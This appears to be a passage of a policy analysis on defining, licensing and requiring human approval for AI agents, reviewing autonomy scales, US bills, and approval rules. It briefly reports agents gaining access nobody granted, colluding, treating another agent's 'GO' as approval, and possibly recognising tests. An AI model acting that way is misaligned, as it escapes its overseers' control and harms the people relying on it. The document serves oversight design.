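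Other scales use the same numbers differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, whose fifth level requires a system that can perform all tasks without oversight. The paper states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) had already placed some web-browsing agents at level 5 of the user-role scale. Both can be right, so a statute that mentions "level 5" has to define the term.

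Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels in "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, although renewal after a minor change could be quick.

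A proposed "assisted evaluation" would set an agent's autonomy level by the least help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches that rate. If it fails, a user gives approvals, then feedback, then more active help, until the agent succeeds.

This procedure makes an agent's autonomy level depend on its ability again. An incompetent agent that runs unattended could receive a low level because it needs help to succeed, even though its owner gives it none. A regulator would do better to examine what the agent does when nobody responds to it. Renewing the certificate would also be awkward for a personal agent whose user connects new apps every week, unless the certificate covered a whole class of tools.

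A statute should also define "user" as a natural person. Feng and colleagues' definition can include another AI system, so an agent could be at level 4 with no human approver.

### What the agent can touch

*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects to scales of autonomy in general because they put a chatbot and an agent that operates other software on one spectrum, distinguished only by how present a person is. The objection is fair if the user's role is the only test. Feng and colleagues partly anticipate it by treating an agent's tools separately. They give the example of an agent that can only use a calculator, which may run all day without supervision and still have very little power to affect anything.

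*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) turns this into a second scale, with five levels for what an agent may access and change. Anthropic's measurements support keeping the two scales separate. Anthropic had Claude score almost a million actions by its customers' agents for risk and autonomy, from 1 to 10. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated. Claude also gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading a risk score of only 2.2, which a financial regulator might consider too low.

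An agent's permissions are fairly easy to inspect, but a list of them can be misleading. Permission to use a browser, for example, includes the ability to move money if the browser is signed in to a bank. Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's did in July.

### Five systems, five tests

Suppose five systems run on the same leading model, and a drafter is considering these thresholds:

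- **Computing power:** training took more than 10^25 FLOPs.
- **Ability:** the system completes day-long software tasks at least half the time.
- **Actions alone:** it takes more than 100 outside actions in a row without a person.
- **Permission:** it may spend money, send messages or change files outside a sandbox.
- **User's role:** level 4 or 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

Both versions of the coding agent work on a programmer's own computer, and the unattended one works overnight. The personal agent can buy things within a monthly cap without asking each time.

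| System | Computing power | Ability | Actions alone | Permission | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered |
| The same agent, unattended | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Personal agent that can spend money | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Disputed |
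| Team of research agents in a laboratory | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The computing-power test gives the same result in every case because the model is the same. Only the test based on what an agent does alone and the test based on the user's role clearly separate the two coding agents, so a drafter concerned about missing supervision needs one of those two tests.

The chatbot can only search and reply, but its model could complete a day's programming if it had the tools. The ability test therefore covers the chatbot if the rule refers to the model, but not if it refers to the whole system. The Sanders–Casar bill's phrase about easy modification suggests that its rule refers to the model.

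For a coding agent that asks before running each command, "may change files" could mean with approval or without it. ChatGPT Wallet raises the same question today, since the user approves every purchase. The user's role is clearer than the name of level 4, "approver", suggests. A level 4 approver hears from the agent only occasionally, whereas this programmer decides on every command.

The personal agent may take thousands of actions in a month while its user messages it every day. The count never reaches 100 if any message restarts it, but soon does if only approval of a specific action counts. The agent's autonomy level is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they can give feedback, change direction or pause the agent, which resembles level 3. If a user sets a spending cap and stops monitoring the agent, the arrangement is closer to level 4. *OpenAI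 wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects future limits to cover categories of goods and periods of time as well as amounts, so the user's role could shrink further without any change to the model.

If each of the 50 agents in the research team takes 60 actions, every agent is within the limit, but the team has taken 3,000 actions. Osogami would add them up in an "action graph", which records how each agent's work feeds into the others', but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, without a common controller. On paper, the team has no permission to touch anything outside its sandbox, but neither did the July agents. Most of the team's agents take their instructions from another agent, and the researcher's role as user may be only to watch the team as a whole.

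A drafter who wants to cover this last system should also avoid copying the AI Agent Index's criteria. Staufer and colleagues left out companies' internal products because they were documenting what the public can use, but the same exclusion in a statute would exempt a laboratory's most powerful agents.

### Ordinary software and small design changes

A definition can cover too much. Automated trading programs buy and sell on financial exchanges without a person approving each trade. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes them as rigidly following pre-programmed strategies, with no reasoning of their own. The tests for actions alone, permission and the user's role could each still cover these programs, as well as a nightly backup script that deletes old files.

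A definition based on how agents work can still include simple automated systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a fixed workflow by its cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome, but a thermostat does all three. Requiring that an AI model choose the actions would exclude the thermostat but still include a bank's fraud detector that blocks suspicious cards. Staufer and colleagues' criteria would exclude the detector because they require an agent to adapt to new tasks, make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer. However, requiring adaptability would also exempt a dangerous agent built for one narrow purpose.

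A definition can also fail because developers find it easy to avoid:

- A coding agent with a limit of 100 actions writes a script containing 1,000 commands and runs it as one action.
- A developer adds a pause button to a level 5 agent. It is no longer at level 5, even if nobody ever presses the button.
- A model has no permissions and only "recommends" actions, but a separate program carries out every recommendation.
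- A company trains a model just below the compute threshold and lets it reason for longer in use.

Osogami admits that people could exploit loopholes in a limit on actions, and would rely on legal penalties to deter them. Better drafting can close some of these loopholes, though no similar fix exists for the compute threshold. A statute can treat the model, the scaffold and any program that carries out their output as one system, and count effects, such as payments made or files deleted, instead of commands.

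For everyday harms, the most workable definition probably combines tests, covering a system if an AI model chooses its actions, those actions can have effects listed in the statute, and no natural person approves each such effect. This covers the payroll agent and the unattended coding agent, but not the chatbot or the coding agent that asks for approval. It would not satisfy Cohen and colleagues, who worry about agents capable of taking permissions that nobody gave them. A rule aimed at that danger needs to test what agents are able to do, or use computing power as a stand-in, although both approaches have flaws.

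### When users set the autonomy

Many of these tests depend on settings that the developer does not control, such as the permissions that users give their Dots. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that agents businesses build in ChatGPT need human approval by default for actions that change something, but that the agent's author can configure this requirement. In other business products, Staufer and colleagues found that the software is often at level 1 or 2 while an employee is designing an agent. Once deployed, the agent may run at levels 3 to 5, started by an incoming email with nobody present.

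Users do change approval settings. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The setting alone does not show whether anyone is supervising. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them were evidently watching.

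The developer often cannot tell which case it is dealing with. When other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic cannot reliably link their separate requests into one session or see whether a person reviews the result later. It concludes that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, and that tests before release cannot fully establish it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem, in which regulators assume that businesses using agents understand and control them, although much of that knowledge and control lies with the suppliers.

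A legislator could hold the developer responsible for the highest level of autonomy its product offers. An autonomy certificate would work this way, since it states a maximum. But a single automatic-approval switch would then put the whole product in the strictest category, even for users who never turn it on. Holding the person who turns it on responsible would be more precise, but for consumer agents that could place legal duties on millions of people who mostly haven't read the statute.

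A limit built into a product also does not bind people who can change its code. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven had publicly available code for their agent framework or scaffold, and anyone who can edit a scaffold can delete the step where the agent waits for approval.

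## Licensing and registering agents

Licensing requires official permission in advance, while registration only puts an agent or its provider on an official list, with or without a check. Either requirement can apply to the model, the agent product built on it, the company that sells the product, or a particular customer's use of it. The choice matters when somebody deletes an approval step from an agent's scaffold, because a license for the unchanged model would stay valid, but a license for the product would no longer cover the altered agent.

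### Model, product, provider and deployment

A startup might build a payroll agent on a leading laboratory's model and sell it to a restaurant chain, which then connects the agent to its bank account. Each kind of license would involve a different check and usually a different applicant.

| What needs a license | Who applies | What the authority checks | After an update | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
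| Model | The laboratory | Dangerous abilities and tendencies, security of the weights | New check after significant retraining, but not after a change of scaffold | Expensive tests, few applicants |
| Agent product | The startup | Tools, approval steps, resistance to hidden instructions | New check when the startup changes the model, tools or prompts | Moderate, but repeated often |
| Provider | The startup | Its record, security, finances and handling of complaints | None until renewal | Low |
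| Deployment | The restaurant chain | What the agent can touch and who supervises it | New check when the chain connects another account | Low for each case, very high in total |

The number of applicants matters more than the difficulty of each check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories, so one agency could plausibly test all of their models. But if 100,000 businesses applied to deploy agents in a year and each application took an official two days, the authority would need about 900 full-time reviewers. The restaurant chain would also have to reapply whenever it changed banks.

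A provider license avoids most of this work and remains valid when agents are updated, but it gives little information about any particular agent. It is useful mainly because revoking it is a penalty, since a company can't do business without it.

Only the deployment license factors in the restaurant chain's bank account, and some researchers have looked for ways to make such licenses manageable. Osogami's gradually rising limit on unsupervised actions works much like a deployment license, and autonomy certificates could too if a law required them. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would instead decide which systems need a license by how they are used. Firms in high-risk fields would have to show before deployment that their AI is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. The firm would bear the burden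 of proof, so an authority that remained unsure would refuse the license.

Requiring licenses only for listed uses, such as payroll or prescriptions, would greatly reduce the number of applications, but it suits general-purpose agents poorly. For example, a personal agent that pays its user's nanny every Friday is running a payroll, but neither the user nor the developer is likely to have thought of applying for a license.

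### The bills before Congress

At least five bills in the US Congress would license, register or test AI models or the companies behind them. None has become law. Four of them would regulate models, and would cover agents only through the models those agents run on.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, 2026, is the clearest example of licensing among the five. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private bodies called independent verification organizations would assess the developer's safety work, overseen by a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

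Approval at release would miss internal systems like OpenAI's July research model. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), evidently written with such cases in mind, cited developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". It called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. These monitors could cover internal models if the law gave them access.

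The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published on December 2 by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would add civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

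A power to block is weaker than a license because a developer can release a model if the government does nothing. Under a licensing law, the developer must wait for approval, even if the application sits unread. Drafters who want the protection of a license without indefinite waits could set a deadline, but they would still have to specify whether an application is approved or refused if the authority misses it.

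The SAFE AI Act also has two provisions that come closer to agents:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require developers to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, which is work that agents do.
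- Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would presumably have had a claim against OpenAI. The payroll agent is harder, because the startup may have removed the approval step that would have prevented the loss, and a final text should say whether the laboratory still pays.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on registration and outside verification and does not require approval before release. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the first version in July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July version, leaves stronger state laws in force.

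The July text is still useful to a drafter because it works out who owes what. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and then adds duties in tiers:

- **Any frontier developer** publishes a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and reports critical safety incidents.
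- **A large developer** (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, measured over 36 months) also registers with the Commerce Department, publishes a safety framework and undergoes a yearly audit.
- **A very large developer** (over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending) also retains a licensed verifier, which may inspect its unredacted records at any time.

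The bill would register companies and license the verifiers that judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the government would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum for the bill's other violations.

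OpenAI would have had to report the July attack under this text, since "loss of control" counts as a critical safety incident. An emergency order would have been harder to justify. The text defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The attack did not cause harm on that scale, so the Secretary would have needed evidence that far greater harm could follow.

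Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers could not deploy a covered model without complying with the testing program, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets maximum fines.

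The bill could lead to a fuller license later. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the department would have to write a plan recommending certification procedures and licensing requirements, based on its test results on self-replication, scheming and "autonomous decisionmaking", among other things. It makes sense to find out what the tests can measure before deciding what to require, if there is time. In September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that both senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

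Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the only one of the five aimed directly at agents. It provides for vetting companies that offer agents, such as the startup in the payroll example, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Supervising companies suits the FTC, which usually deals with how firms treat their customers. But vetting providers has the weakness described above, because an honest and solvent company can still sell an agent that pays the wrong people.

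| Bill | What a developer or provider must do first | Who checks | Does it reach agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Get approval before release | Independent verifiers | Through the model |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Let evaluators test the model and meet federal standards | Government evaluators | Mostly through the model, but it could limit automated research |
| FRONTIER (July text) | Register and publish a framework, if large | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Through the model |
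| Risk Evaluation | Comply with the testing program | Energy Department | Through the model |
| AI AGENT | Undergo vetting as a provider | Vetting supervised by the FTC | Directly, through the provider |

A threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out many models that can run an agent. Llama 3.1, for example, took less than 40% of that to train. Neither the July FRONTIER text nor the Risk Evaluation Act would apply to an agent built on it, even one with full control of a payroll. Of the five bills, the AI AGENT Act would be the most likely to cover such an agent.

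### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States already has something close to a licensing system for AI models, although Congress never voted for one. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

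On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No statute required OpenAI to agree, but a voluntary review is hard to refuse when the government can take a product off the market, as it had just done to a competitor.

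In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The criteria were still secret in November, when The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not release information about the framework. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, although none of the bills that would require independent verifiers has passed.

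This arrangement's one real advantage is speed. The government acted within weeks in June, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Under an informal system, tests can also change as soon as a new danger appears.

If the standard for a test is secret, developers can't prepare for it, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. ARI wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for prohibiting, restricting or pausing deployment. The July FRONTIER text contains most of such a procedure, including written reasons, conditions for lifting the order, an expiry date and court review. It would also have made that procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials presumably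 couldn't have used export controls for that purpose, though they could still have cited a different one.

Some critics of informal licensing want more regulation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups objected that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow, and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits. Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does.

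The existing practice also weakens the common argument that licensing bills would let officials delay a product, because officials already do so. Without a statutory license, the largest developers may still face an unwritten one, at least under this administration.

### Delay and the choice of examiner

Even a short review takes up a large part of a model's useful life. A 30-day wait would have taken up about 40% of the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For an agent product, the delay could also make users less safe if a startup needed a new license before it could fix a security flaw. A statute can avoid this by letting providers install urgent fixes immediately and report them afterward.

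Much of the review of a model can take place before the model is finished, for example by evaluators based inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect private verifiers to be quicker than officials. In a June fact sheet on an earlier draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) called the verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Andrew Freedman, head of the group Fathom, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that rules fixed in law would fall behind the technology, while competing verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, could keep up.

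The Institute for Security and Technology is less sure. In a critique of a similar plan, it argues that a private industry of assessors would have to start from scratch, and that with so few laboratories to examine, the government might be faster and more independent. Independence is the bigger worry, because the July text lets developers choose their own verifiers, and a verifier that often finds problems may lose clients. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report on the verifiers' independence every year. Having the regulator assign verifiers would address the conflict more directly.

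Either approach needs funding for competent staff. The institute points out that a check before release is binding only to the extent that the agency can carry it out. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees and higher pay for experts, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The July bill moved the job to a new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, found no funding or hiring authority for that office, which would have had 180 days to write its main rules. An understaffed office would delay every release if each one needed a license, but might let everything through if releases went ahead unless the office acted to stop them.

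Industry groups also object to what examiners would see. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, said that the June draft's audits could put trade secrets at risk. The July text lets developers redact secrets from published reports but not from what the verifier sees. That seems a fair compromise, although it makes the verifiers attractive targets for spies.

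### Whether licenses favor large firms

The cost of a license falls hardest on small companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The history of licensing proposals also makes people suspicious of them. OpenAI, already a market leader, openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company can sincerely fear a technology and still benefit from rules that keep out its competitors.

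The reply is fairly good for model licenses. Training a frontier model costs so much that few small companies attempt it, and under the July FRONTIER text the most expensive duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion. A startup that only builds on someone else's model would have no duties.

That reply fails for product licenses, because scaffolds cost little to build and small companies write many of them. The startup with the payroll agent might spend more on its license application than on its software, while a laboratory that sells its own agents could spread the cost over millions of subscribers. Exempting small providers would solve the competition problem but make the rule less safe, since a three-person company's agent can empty a bank account just as OpenAI's can. A lighter rule for everyone, such as free registration plus a duty to report serious incidents,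 would probably harm competition less.

### Checks that expire when the agent changes

In OpenAI's tests after the July incident, its models behaved far better with ChatGPT's software and instructions than without them. An examiner who tested a model only with those safeguards might reasonably have approved it, but the approval would have been very little evidence of how the model would behave once they were removed.

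The July FRONTIER text covers changes to the model but probably not changes to the scaffold. It counts the computing power used in any later "substantial modification" of a model and requires the regulator to define that term. Writing a new scaffold involves no training, so the count would stay the same even if the scaffold turned a chatbot into a fully autonomous agent.

One remedy is to test the model with its safeguards off and the most capable scaffold the examiner can build. A model that passes is more likely to stay safe when other people deploy it. But someone may later build a better scaffold, and Cohen and colleagues would add that a sufficiently capable agent may recognize the test. The test would also fail models that are safe in the products people use.

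The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device, and the manufacturer then needs no new application for changes that follow the plan. A license for the payroll agent could similarly allow new prompts, new models from an approved list and new reports, but require a new check before the agent gained another way to move money or lost an approval step. This would cover most of the changes a startup makes in an ordinary month, but it would work less well for personal agents, whose users keep connecting new accounts.

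Licensing mistakes are hardest to correct for open-weight models. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June because they ran on computers that it controlled or that its customers' contracts covered. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no authority can recall every copy, and withdrawing the license affects only people who comply. A check before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for one that its developer hosts, and evaluators should assume that someone will eventually remove every safeguard.

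## Requiring human approval of consequential actions

A licensing authority examines an agent before anyone uses it, whereas an approval rule applies while the agent is working. The rule still applies after the developer updates the model or the user connects a new account, as long as the agent can't get around the approval step.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the most detailed official guidance on approving agents' actions. It recommends enforcing approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. For a purchasing agent, this means the payment software should refuse any order that lacks a required approval.

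### A sample rule

Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to order supplies. It places about 60 orders a month, at an average of $80. A rule for such agents could read:

1. The agent must obtain approval before it places an order over $200, takes its unapproved spending above $1,500 in a week, buys anything the seller will not take back for a full refund, or commits the buyer to future payments.
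2. The approver must be a named natural person with authority to spend the amount. Software may not approve on that person's behalf.
3. The request must show the seller, items, quantities, total price, delivery date, refund terms and any future payments. The payment software must take these details from the order itself, not from the agent's description of it.
4. An approval covers one order. It lapses after 24 hours, or if any detail in the request changes.
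5. If the approver does not answer within 24 hours, the agent must not place the order.
6. The deployer must keep a record for two years of each request, who answered it and when, and what the agent then bought.

### Which actions count

A limit on the price of each order is the simplest test, but an agent can stay under it by splitting its purchases. Without the weekly total in clause 1, the agent could place 50 orders of $199 and spend $9,950 without asking anyone for approval. Requiring approval for every order would prevent this, but the dentist would then get 60 requests a month, mostly for gloves and paper cups.

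The refund condition concerns reversibility, which is harder to judge than price. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts requests to its IT support agent by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos puts access requests in the first group because they are "fully reversible", but withdrawing access does not undo the disclosure if someone has already read the files.

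An action's legal effect includes the future payments it requires. A $30-a-month software subscription is well below the $200 limit, but a three-year contract commits the practice to $1,080.

None of these tests would catch a $90 order for an unfamiliar anesthetic, which could harm a patient. A rule based on effects on people would also require approval for anything the practice uses in treatment. Software can read the price from an order, but the practice would need to keep a list of treatment products for it to check.

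IMDA also recommends requiring approval for unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. An order for 40 boxes of gloves would also need approval if the practice normally buys four. This requirement can catch mistakes that legislators did not think to list. However, the deployer decides what is normal, so a regulator would have difficulty proving a violation.

### Who approves, and what they see

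During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents treated another agent's "GO" as authorization. Clause 2 would invalidate that approval, but a natural person can also be the wrong approver. When someone requests a password reset, Dayos' agent proposes a fix and waits for that person to confirm it. This doesn't protect against an impostor, who would confirm the fix. Similarly, the receptionist in the dental practice who wants a new chair shouldn't approve it.

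If clause 2 required approval only from "the user", the receptionist could approve the chair. The shorter wording would be fine for a consumer agent that spends its user's own money. As a rule of thumb, IMDA advises businesses not to let users give an agent more permissions than the users themselves have.

A person with authority to approve a request may still not understand it. IMDA gives the example of people who build software with an agent but lack the expertise to review its code. A stricter clause 2 could require the approver to have a relevant qualification, or require a second approver for orders above, say, $5,000.

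IMDA prefers that approvers see a short, clear request rather than long logs, with useful extras such as the risk of the action or a confidence score. But a clear request can still be false. For example, an agent controlled by an attacker might describe $500 of gift cards as gloves. Clause 3 therefore requires the details to come from the order. If it required only "a clear explanation", the agent could write the explanation itself, and IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately describe what it does.

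The approver may also need more than a yes-or-no choice. IMDA suggests letting people edit a complex plan before it goes ahead and requiring a written justification for high-risk actions. Adding a justification requirement for large orders to clause 3 would slow the dentist down and leave some evidence of what they considered, although a busy dentist could still just type "needed".

### One order or a month of orders

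Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an AI agent to run its payroll, and one human approval covers a whole month. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a digital authorization before each run. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware then checks every action against the authorization and blocks anything outside it.

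This is far more practical than approving each salary, and the enforcement is strong. But the ceiling equals base salaries plus a margin, so some errors won't exceed it. On a payroll of $500,000, a 5% margin would allow up to $25,000 in overpayments unless another check caught them.

Clause 4 could similarly let one approval cover all orders from listed sellers up to $5,000 in a calendar month. The dentist would answer one request instead of several, but would be approving a budget, and nobody would look at each order before the agent placed it. OpenAI expects ChatGPT Wallet to move toward this kind of approval. Approving a single yearly budget might satisfy a statute that requires "human approval" without defining it, so drafters who want to allow approval of a class of actions should set a maximum amount and duration and provide a way to withdraw the approval.

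### Silence and records

IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the supervisor is unreachable, or when the action is new and nobody has set an approval policy for it. Clause 5 follows this advice. If silence counted as consent, the dentist could only veto orders, and every order placed during a two-week vacation would go through.

Refusing unanswered requests by default also causes problems, since a practice that runs out of anesthetic has to cancel appointments. Passing the request to a second approver after four hours would solve most such cases. Where stopping is dangerous, as with an agent that controls cooling in a chemical plant, the rule should specify a safe action that the agent may take without approval.

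The record in clause 6 has to show whether a person or an agent acted, which is not always obvious afterward. In China, the Doubao phone's agent operates apps for the user, and Lawfare reports that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity and that logs show whether it was acting independently or for a particular user.

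Recording the time of each request and answer also lets an auditor calculate how quickly approvers respond and how often they refuse. IMDA treats very quick answers and few refusals as possible signs of rubber-stamping, though a reliable agent would also get few refusals. Clause 6 leaves the log with the deployer, who may have reason to alter it after an expensive mistake. Terminal 3's log is tamper-proof and includes the actions the hardware blocked. A stricter clause could require both features.

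### Approval settings in current products

Developers already make many of these choices in their default settings. According to Tencent's account in the IMDA framework, its coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, run commands or fetch something from the web. For outside tools, users set rules that allow an action, block it or require the agent to ask for approval.

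In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a command is permanent for that project or command. This seems backward, because a command can delete the same files that an edit would only change. Tencent partly makes up for this by monitoring for suspicious commands. For example, if a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require new approval.

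CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, a command makes a compressed copy of a database, and the explanation describes this as "a read-only operation". The command only reads the original database, but it also creates a second copy of everything in it, which a careful approver might want to consider if the data are sensitive.

Tencent, like OpenAI with its workspace agents, lets customers change the default settings, for example to allow routine file edits in low-risk projects. Under the sample rule, customers could still change every setting except the approval of orders that clause 1 covers.

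### Approval and oversight in existing law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general approval rule. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company therefore normally needs a person to make the decision to reject a loan application, and that person must do more than click to approve an automated result.

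Article 22 of the GDPR has wide exceptions. It allows a fully automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorizes it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result, but this provides review after the decision rather than approval before it. Article 22 also protects only the people a decision is about, so it would not help a dentist whose agent bought the wrong chair.

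Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The article does not require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. In that case, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though some police and border uses are exempt.

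Article 14 does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments now in force moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the duties start in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An agent that orders dental supplies would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to it even after these dates.

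US law on electronic transactions, by contrast, doesn't require a person to approve each contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because software formed it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

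An order that violates the sample rule could therefore still bind the dentist, so a drafter has to decide who bears the loss. Canceling the contract would protect the dentist but shift the loss to a seller who may have had no way of knowing that approval was missing. A state law canceling such contracts might also conflict with E-SIGN. Fining the deployer and leaving the contract in place avoids both problems but does not get the dentist's money back.

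Under the model law, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. This gives online stores a reason to show a confirmation page. The rule was written for a human buyer who types 11 instead of 1, and it does not clearly help a buyer whose own agent made the mistake.

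### Official guidance for agents

The EU's AI Act has no approval rule specific to agents, so the duties that apply depend on what an agent is used for. China, Singapore and Japan have issued guidance that addresses agents directly.

Singapore's voluntary framework, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the most specific. It recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints", including high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions such as payments, and suggests letting users set their own limits. It does not treat approval as necessary for every agent, since it also recognizes arrangements in which a person only observes the agent and may audit its actions afterward.

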